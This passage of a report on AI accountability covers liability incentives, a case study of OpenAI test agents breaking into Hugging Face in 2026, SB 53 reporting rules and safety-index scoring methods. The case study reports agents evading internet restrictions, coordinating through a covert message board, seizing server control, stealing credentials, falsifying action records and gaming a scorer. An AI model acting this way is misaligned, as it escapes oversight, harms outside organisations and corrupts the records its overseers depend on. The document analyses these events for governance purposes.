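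Voluntary standards can matter in such lawsuits. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if the whole industry did something else. In a 1932 case, the owner of a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached its duty of care, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. By the same logic, a developer that skipped a cheap safety test couldn't defend itself just by showing that its competitors skipped it too. A plaintiff could point to NIST's voluntary framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give the framework in a case about a frontier model, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the omission caused the harm.

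European plaintiffs have one route fewer. The EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

### Whether penalties discourage reporting

People who favour tough penalties argue that executives take more care when they stand to lose something themselves. A company pays its fines out of shareholders' money, so the person who approved a reckless launch may lose nothing. An executive who expects to be sued personally has a strong reason to read the safety report before signing it. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

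The same executive also has a reason not to ask for a safety report. If written warnings become evidence, people may stop writing them, and a company that expects a fine for every admitted mistake will admit fewer. Kierans and colleagues describe something similar in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where operators followed formal procedures while overlooking what one study called "uncomfortable knowledge".

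Hiding an incident can cost a developer less than reporting it. Suppose a developer discovers that it broke its own safety framework and that this led to a reportable incident. If it reports the incident, it pays $1 million for the breach. If it stays silent and the state finds out, it pays $2 million, because failing to report is a second violation. With a 30% chance of discovery, silence costs $600,000 on average, which is less than the $1 million for reporting. Silence costs more only if the penalty after discovery rises above about $3.3 million or the chance of discovery rises above 50%.

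The example is based on maximum fines and leaves out lawsuits and reputation, which could make the company more or less likely to report. A report might give a plaintiff evidence worth hundreds of millions of dollars, while a failed cover-up could drive away customers.

The arithmetic supports much heavier penalties for concealment than for honest mistakes. SB 53 partly follows this principle, because an incident isn't itself a violation and the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests. But it sets the same maximum penalty for hiding an incident as for publishing a framework late.

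There is some evidence that liability can encourage openness. Kierans and colleagues cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that nuclear operators with thorough records of their governance can reduce their liability and get better insurance. Nuclear operators have been buying insurance for decades, but AI developers may not find insurers who know how to judge their records.

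Protecting whistleblowers also gives developers more reason to report, without raising any fine. If employees can safely report a cover-up, and the chance of discovery in the example rises from 30% to 60%, silence costs the developer $1.2 million on average, which is more than reporting would cost.

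## All four standards applied to one incident: the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have published accounts of the intrusion, so an assessor can compare them and apply all four standards to the same event.

### What happened

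According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking, to measure the models' full ability. A research model trained to be highly persistent did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The trouble had started two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found it and turned the server into a message board, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.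 The server crashed on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. Staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Two days later they found Hugging Face users' login credentials publicly exposed online and used them to get into the company's production systems. They ran commands on dozens of servers, took further credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

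Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system and said the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know whose model was responsible and had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters, which the attacking agents didn't have, blocked the work, and staff had to switch to an open-weight model.

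OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led OpenAI staff to the agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

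### Where the accounts conflict

The independent evidence comes from one report by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. It reports that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

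The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the main model themselves. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting decisions. The investigation did not cover safeguards, the extent of the breach or OpenAI's planned fixes. The report is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but an assessor who wants to know how OpenAI responded to the early warnings has to rely mostly on OpenAI.

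The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to generate the answers, in less than four hours according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint report. But they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer, a check that OpenAI had never switched on. Other accounts give a different motive. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI on 3 August that the intrusion was "intended to steal an answer key", and Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July.

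OpenAI's own explanation, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), falls between the two. It calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver" but also describes agents that kept attacking days after they had the right answer. Wijk and colleagues are the best source on motive because they read the agents' reasoning, while the attorneys general relied on press reports. The agents' motive doesn't affect whether OpenAI failed to contain its models, but it does affect the remedy, since hiding the answers better wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them.

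OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it described an "even more capable" pre-release model, which sounds like a product about to launch. The August report describes a research prototype similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and not intended for release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model, which contradicts OpenAI's report.

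### The finding sheet

No single law or policy covers everything that went wrong, so the sheet gives a source for each requirement.

| Category | Requirement and source | Evidence | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Apply the safeguards that its own framework demands for internal testing (SB 53) | Filters off and no live monitoring of the agents' reasoning; unclear what the framework demanded for this model | Not shown | Moderate: internal records could settle it either way |
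| Security | Keep models under test off the internet and out of other organisations' systems (OpenAI's own design for the test) | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and entered Hugging Face on 11 July | Not met | Very high: both companies confirm the intrusion |
| Transparency | Tell the victim and the public within 72 hours of establishing its own role (a borrowed benchmark) | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Met | Fairly high: the date of discovery comes from OpenAI |
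| Accountability | Keep a traceable record of who let the test continue and who could have stopped it (OECD principles) | OpenAI mentions "on-call response staff" but doesn't identify who was responsible for the decision | Not shown | Moderate: such a record may exist inside the company |

**Safety.** Turning off the filters was defensible in itself, given what the test was meant to measure, but running the test without a monitor on the agents' reasoning is harder to justify. A monitor that only alerts staff wouldn't have lowered the models' scores, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

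The tasks were also badly chosen. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the benchmark's creators say that some may be impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A persistent model with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up has a strong incentive to cheat. But OpenAI hadn't rated either model Critical, so the strictest safeguards in its framework didn't apply, and OpenAI may have followed a rule that was inadequate.

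**Security.** OpenAI stresses that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, and that the flaw they used in July was different from the one it had fixed days earlier. This makes the failure more understandable, but the agents still crossed a boundary that OpenAI was supposed to enforce. They did so through the same server, in the same kind of test, a day after testing resumed.

How slow OpenAI was depends on where an assessor starts counting.

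| Starting point | End point | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first get around the internet restrictions through the server, 26 May | Alert that exposed the July activity, 19 July | 54 |
| Staff trace an alert to the message board, 27 June | Same | 22 |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Same | 11 |
| Agents first breach Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links the breach to its agents, 20 July | 9 |

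The 11-day figure is the fairest measure of detection time, because the first two intervals mostly measure how long OpenAI took to act on activity that some of its employees had already noticed. None of the standards on the sheet sets a deadline for detection, so the delay isn't a separate breach.

**Transparency.** The 72-hour benchmark comes from New York's RAISE Act, which wasn't yet in force and covers reports to the state. OpenAI easily met it, but by then Hugging Face had already detected the attack, contained it and told the public.

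The verdict covers only the July intrusion. OpenAI said in its August report that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). The company was still using some 7,000 processors to search about 50 petabytes of training and test data, which it expected could take months. To judge those notices, an assessor would need to know when OpenAI discovered each case.

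**Accountability.** OpenAI says the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July didn't know about the message board, but its own report says responders had identified the board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if nobody told those leaders, but that would be a serious failure to escalate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

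The public should be able to learn which executive was responsible for the test and what authority the on-call staff had, though it would be unfair to publish the name of an engineer who happened to be on call. OpenAI has promised to clarify who can pause or end such activity, which suggests this was unclear before. Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board's safety committee have reviewed the investigation and the fixes, but that doesn't identify who was accountable for the original decisions.

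### Why SB 53 probably didn't require a report

The California State Assembly committee analysis lists the law's four types of critical safety incident, which an assessor can use to check the press view that no report was due.

| Type of incident | The July intrusion | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury | No |
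| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The right kind of conduct, but far too little harm | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury | No |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some records | Arguable |

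The second type has a very high threshold. MultiState (2025) summarises catastrophic risk as the risk of injury to 50 or more people or $1 billion in damage. The conduct fits the definition well, because the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes models that evade their developer's control. But no public account puts the damage near $1 billion, and a fall in the value of Hugging Face's shares wouldn't have counted towards that figure.

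The fourth type doesn't require an injury, so the press's conclusion is less certain here. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified the record of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception probably doesn't apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which may not count as "controls or monitoring", and the falsifications the investigators saw were small trials.

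OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That seems to contradict the investigators, who found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be right, since a log can accurately record a false output. A regulator would still have to decide whether the false outputs counted as deceiving the developer, and whether they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Anyone arguing that they showed such a risk could cite OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot". The reporting duty should be marked "disputed", though the stronger reading is that no report was due.

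The gap in the other three types was at least partly deliberate. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm". Lawmakers may have wanted to spare the state too many trivial reports. But when a developer loses control of hundreds of agents and they break into another company, whether the developer has to tell California depends largely on whether somebody gets hurt. If the same agents had entered a hospital's network and disrupted a patient's treatment, a report could have been compulsory, even though the failure of containment was identical. The reporting rule was therefore inadequate even if OpenAI complied fully with it in July.

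### OpenAI's response and its request to California

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. The attorneys general's letter went further, asking OpenAI to preserve evidence, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it had them under control. A temporary halt to these tests is reasonable, but a long one would have left OpenAI unable to measure the danger. Tests of this kind were part of its evidence for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical.

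On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web. That requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover the June takeover of OpenAI's own server, which was the best warning the company had, although OpenAI also asked for stronger rules to stop models from getting around internal controls.

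Critics doubted OpenAI's motives more than the proposal. Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed the request but found OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved during debate on the bill. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the costs could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. The strength of this objection depends on how California drafts the change. If the new duties apply only above SB 53's existing revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt. Kimura also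 accepted that the protections might be needed, and a rule can be useful even if the company asking for it stands to benefit.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI in November, under laws other than SB 53. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's dates for the June and July warnings support that charge. The earlier takeover had already shown that agents would attack the server, which weakens OpenAI's best defense, that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and the agents found another.

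The lawsuit also alleges deception. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI had assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. If the state proves that OpenAI gave this assurance and that the oversight was lacking, the finding sheet would need a second transparency row marked "not met". OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour.

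Bonta called the intrusion "only one of 80 known incidents". According to IBTimes UK, these are cases in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An assessor cannot compare the 80 incidents directly with the 100 organisations OpenAI notified, because one incident can affect several organisations.

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the $500,000 or more a day that OpenAI says it spends reviewing past agent activity. A court could count violations very differently, for example by counting misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and the Associated Press reports that the state is seeking an order to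 change how the company operates. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to monitor every test and prove that its test environments are secure would probably matter more than the fines.

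## Turning findings into scores and rankings

The finding sheet for the Hugging Face intrusion has one "met", one "not met" and two "not shown". If each verdict counts equally, OpenAI scores between 25% and 75%. But equal weighting makes telling a victim promptly count as much as keeping AI agents out of the victim's servers. Anyone scoring the findings has to decide how much each one matters, how to combine them and what to do about missing evidence, and those choices can determine which company ranks first.

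### Expert grades and checklists

The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgment. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent it to seven specialists in AI safety and governance. They gave letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise. The institute set no fixed weights within a domain, so one expert could base a grade mainly on a company's own tests and another on its use of outside testers. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

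A 2025 scorecard divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gives each of 16 companies one point for every indicator that public evidence supports. OpenAI scored highest with 25 points (83%) and Apple lowest with 4 (13%). The average was 53%.

| | AI Safety Index | White House scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Who scores | Seven experts, each in selected domains | Two researchers score everything, and the whole team settles disagreements |
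| Scale | Letters from A+ (4.3) to F (0) | 1 or 0 |
| Weights | Each expert's choice within a domain; six equal domains | 30 equal indicators |
| Evidence | Public material up to 3 June 2026, plus a survey that five of the nine companies answered | Public material only, on the flagship models of December 2024 |
| What outsiders can check | The evidence and the averaged grades | Every point, with its source and justification |

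The checklist is easier to verify, but it doesn't let graders weigh one fact against another. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers knew this but still gave the point because they had decided to credit any step in the right direction. The experts behind the AI Safety Index could consider Meta's whole record. One called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues", and Meta got a D- for current harms.

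A checklist also needs a rule for requirements that don't apply. The White House scorecard counts them as met, so Anthropic, whose models didn't generate images or audio, got all four points for watermarking. If watermarking were left out, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 76.9% (20 out of 26 points), almost the same as Google's 76.7%. Dropping a requirement that doesn't apply is fairer than giving a company credit for it.

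### The results for nine companies

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
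| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain. The experts gave the top three companies some credit for their research and their support of outside researchers, but found that none had an explicit strategy.

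Overall scores can hide changes in individual domains. Anthropic scored 2.67 in the previous edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025, and 2.66 in this one, although it improved in four domains and got worse in two, including a fall from B to C+ in risk assessment. Letter grades and ranks can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, though one passage of the summer report still lists 2.28 as a C+. In December only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh, so xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more informative than its drop of three places.

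The two editions aren't fully comparable either. The institute added two indicators on current harms, covering safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

### Recalculating Anthropic's grade

Readers who try to reproduce Anthropic's score from its six letters will get a different number:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score is 2.66, which differs from the average of the domain letters because of rounding. The institute averages the unrounded domain scores, and it treats the value of each letter as the minimum score needed to earn it. A score of 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but it earns a C+ because it falls short of 2.7. A domain score can therefore be up to 0.4 points above the value of its letter, or up to 0.7 points in the case of an F. For all nine companies, the average of the letters is lower than the published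 score.

The six domains also give safety far more weight than the other categories. Four of them mainly concern safety: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety. Anthropic's average across these is 2.25. Information sharing (3.3) roughly matches transparency, and governance (3.0) matches accountability. If the three categories count equally, Anthropic's score is (2.25 + 3.3 + 3.0) / 3 = 2.85, a B-. Its grade improves because safety, its weakest category, makes up a third of the total instead of two-thirds.

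| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Three equal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.85 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.23 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 2.08 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

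The top four companies stay in the same order under all three methods. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, which is unsurprising because their published scores differ by 0.01.

None of the index's six domains measures security. If security became a fourth, equally weighted category, Anthropic's total would range from 2.14 with an F in security to 3.21 with an A+, so its overall grade could be anything from a C to a B.

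The ranking in the White House scorecard also depends on the weights. Google beats Microsoft by 77% to 73% when the 30 indicators count equally. When the eight commitments count equally instead, Microsoft wins by 74% to 72%, mainly because it did better on model-weight security and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, two commitments with few indicators. Both methods are defensible, so an assessor should choose the weights before seeing the results and also publish the ranking under at least one reasonable alternative.

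### How the averaging rule picks the winner

Suppose Firm A scores 80 each for safety, transparency and accountability but 20 for security, while Firm B scores 60 in all four.

| Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by four | 65 | 60 | Firm A |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fourth root | 56.6 | 60 | Firm B |
| Lowest score | 20 | 60 | Firm B |

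The arithmetic mean, which both scorecards use, lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is reasonable for similar items, such as ten kinds of disclosure, where a company that publishes nine is nearly as open as one that publishes all ten. It makes less sense across the four categories, because an excellent system card doesn't protect the model's weights from theft. Firm A would tie with Firm B even with a security score of zero.

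The geometric mean lowers a score more sharply as a weakness gets worse. Firm A would need at least 25.3 for security to match Firm B. The geometric mean suits a general ranking in which no category should be optional, but a single zero reduces the whole score to zero. Six of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have an F for existential safety, so a geometric mean of their grades, with F counted as zero, would tie all six for last place. Meta and Mistral would tie, although Meta did better in every other domain.

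Using a developer's lowest category score as its overall score is right when one failure is enough to make the developer unsuitable. A customer deciding whether to trust a developer with military secrets should care about Firm A's 20, not its three 80s. But under this rule a developer gets no credit for improving anything except its worst category, and one mistaken grade can decide the result.

An assessor can combine the rules by setting a minimum score for each category and ranking only the firms that meet every minimum. With a minimum of 40, Firm A doesn't qualify for the ranking, and the reader can see that its security score is the reason. The assessor still has to justify choosing 40 instead of 20.

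All these calculations assume that the distances between grades reflect differences in risk. The index treats the step from D to C as equal to the step from B to A, but nobody has shown that the two represent the same reduction in risk.

### Whether the raters agree

The two researchers behind the White House scorecard agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. If each of them had given out points at random at the overall rate of about 53%, they would have agreed about half the time:

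0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50

Statisticians correct for chance agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Here it would be roughly (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.51, which people usually call moderate. The researchers blamed the vague wording of the commitments for much of the disagreement. It is hard to say, for example, what a company has to do to "advance privacy".

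The whole team discussed the 117 disputed scores and agreed on each. Still, there were about seven disputes per company, which is a reason not to take small differences seriously, such as OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic.

The AI Safety Index keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. An average of C could mean that three experts all gave a C, or that they gave an A, a C and an F. Confidentiality may help experts grade powerful companies honestly, but the institute could publish each company's highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the experts.

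Comparisons between domains also need some caution because different experts graded different domains. If the strictest experts graded existential safety, that could partly explain its low scores. The institute warns that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgments, and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

### Scores when evidence is missing

Companies score zero on the White House scorecard when the researchers find no public evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies got zero for security of model weights because they had published nothing that counted, though they may still protect their weights. The researchers note that some of the companies barely develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them. But each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

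The scorecard gives two averages for this commitment, 17% in its summary and 23% in its results. Palantir's score alone could account for the difference. One table gives the company full marks, but the text says no company got them. With Palantir at zero, the average is 17%. Outsiders can find such mistakes only when a scorecard publishes every point.

Under the earlier rule for missing evidence, an assessor would report a range instead of a zero. In the next table, a missed point counts as a proven failure only if it concerns publishing information or watermarking, which outsiders can mostly check. All other missed points count as "not shown".

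| Company | Met | Not met | Not shown | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 2 | 3 | 83% to 93% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 0 | 6 | 80% to 100% |
| Google | 23 | 1 | 6 | 77% to 97% |
| Apple | 4 | 10 | 16 | 13% to 67% |

Apple's highest possible score is below the lowest possible scores of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it ranks last whatever the missing evidence would show. The other three companies' ranges overlap, and there isn't enough evidence to determine which of them kept its promises best. An accurate ranking would put those three in one group.

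The AI Safety Index lets its experts decide how to treat missing evidence, and they disagreed. When they looked at how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation. Each company's governance grade therefore depends partly on how the experts interpreted the lack of evidence. The institute admits it often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from one that just doesn't publish them.

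### Better documents, same conduct

A developer can raise its score by improving what it writes. Suppose a scorecard has ten requirements, six about what a developer publishes and four about what it does. In the first year, a developer meets two of the six and two of the four, so it scores 40%. It then hires a good policy writer and meets all six publishing requirements. Its score doubles to 80%, although it treats its models exactly as before. An assessor can show this by reporting separate scores for publishing, which rose from 33% to 100%, and conduct, which stayed at 50%.

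Scores can be hard to interpret. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74% on the White House scorecard, compared with 41% for the other companies. The forum publishes guidance partly meant to help companies follow voluntary commitments. Its members may behave better, or they may just know better what to document. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a similar limit because it rewards companies for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows.

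The AI Safety Index aims to assess what companies do as well as what they write. It grades written frameworks in one domain and the tests that companies actually ran in another, and it separates whistleblower policies from the treatment of whistleblowers. But the institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true. It ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's agents had begun to get around the company's internet restrictions, but the experts had no way of knowing. They did notice a related weakness, because OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

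Testing models directly reduces reliance on company documents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, that covers 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the worst at 62.8%. But two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process, so a single safety rank for Google would obscure both results.

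These tests measure how models behave, so they can't show who approves a release or how well a company protects its model weights. Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nothing suggests that the connection affected the results, but readers should know about it when OpenAI's model ranks first.

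### When a campaign group does the grading

The Future of Life Institute runs public campaigns on AI, such as Protect What's Human, and lists them beside the index on its home page. According to its own summary, the institute also wants the index to influence companies by "creating reputational pressure". When the summer edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", Axios reported. A company with a low grade can reasonably ask whether it got that grade for its safety practices or just for disagreeing with a campaign.

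The institute has several safeguards against bias. Outside experts assign the grades as volunteers, and the institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They use written grading scales with absolute standards, so a company doesn't fail just because others did better. The institute also publishes the evidence the experts saw, lets companies add to it through the survey, and invites corrections. These are serious precautions, and they make it fairly easy to challenge a wrong fact.

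They have less effect on the choice of what to measure, because the institute picks the indicators, collects the evidence and selects the experts. One indicator gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. Another gives credit for endorsing an open letter that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, although a company could run excellent safety tests and still oppose such a ban.

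These two indicators probably matter little for most companies. If all ten indicators in the information-sharing domain counted equally, the two together could change an overall score by at most 0.14 points. But Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. Because the experts chose their own weights, nobody outside the panel can tell whether the two indicators decided fifth place. The institute could settle this by publishing the scores without them.

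Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is partly right, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder when anyone can download the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments and, according to the institute, hasn't published it.

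Strict experts would affect the letter grades more than the ranking. A panel that fears human extinction may give every company a lower grade for existential safety than a less worried panel would, without changing who comes first. The White House scorecard, which has no existential safety domain, also ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, though it puts OpenAI first. This is only modest support for the index's ranking, because the two assessments were made about a year and a half apart and both depend heavily on what the companies chose to publish. The index also takes its criteria for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence about them, from SaferAI, so bad scores from both organisations are not independent findings.

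## How to compare failures with those of other industries

The best grade in the AI Safety Index is a C+, but ranking AI developers against each other can't show whether the whole group is careless by the standards of airlines, drug companies or nuclear plants. To judge that, an assessor needs a comparator, meaning another industry, or a case from it, to measure a developer's conduct against. An assessor could make almost any company look good or bad by picking a convenient comparator, so the choice should follow a fixed procedure and be made before the result is known.

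### Five steps

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, and California law probably didn't require a report because nobody was hurt. An assessor might want to know whether that is normal for a dangerous industry.

1. **State a narrow question.** "Is AI regulated as well as nuclear power?" is too broad. "Must a company tell the authorities when a safeguard fails but nobody gets hurt?" has an answer in the text of the rules.
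2. **Choose a comparator that shares the relevant feature.** Here the feature is the possibility of a rare but very severe accident, which makes harmless failures valuable as warnings. Nuclear power shares it.
3. **Match the category and the type of failure.** Both rules concern transparency towards an authority, and both events involve a technical safeguard that didn't work. A nuclear company's accounting fraud would be the wrong match.
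4. **Find a common measure.** Hours from discovery to report will do. An American nuclear operator has eight hours to report a condition that could have stopped a vital safety system from working. OpenAI probably had no deadline at all.
5. **List the differences that could explain the result.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, wants immediate reports partly because it may have to act at once to protect the public. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may pass them on, but SB 53's reporting section gives it no power to intervene. That could justify a longer deadline, but not the lack of any duty to report.

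The second step, choosing an industry for comparison, is the easiest to abuse. A critic of AI companies will choose aviation, while a lobbyist will choose ordinary software, which companies routinely sell with known faults. Frontier AI shares features with both, so it is worth making both comparisons and reporting both results. The best comparison also depends on the question. Drug companies are a good match for questions about testing before release, defence contractors for the theft of secrets, and banks for executives who overrule their own risk staff.

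### Types of failure

The third step needs a way to classify failures by cause. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024), in *Navigating AI Compliance*, derive one from eleven cases in seven fields, including nuclear power, finance and biotechnology. In an institutional failure, leaders don't commit to compliance, or don't create the policies and posts it needs. In a procedural failure, the company has a policy, but its daily procedures or staff training don't match it. In a performance failure, an employee doesn't follow an established process, or an automated system doesn't work as intended. The types can overlap, and the study classifies the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as both a procedural and a performance failure.

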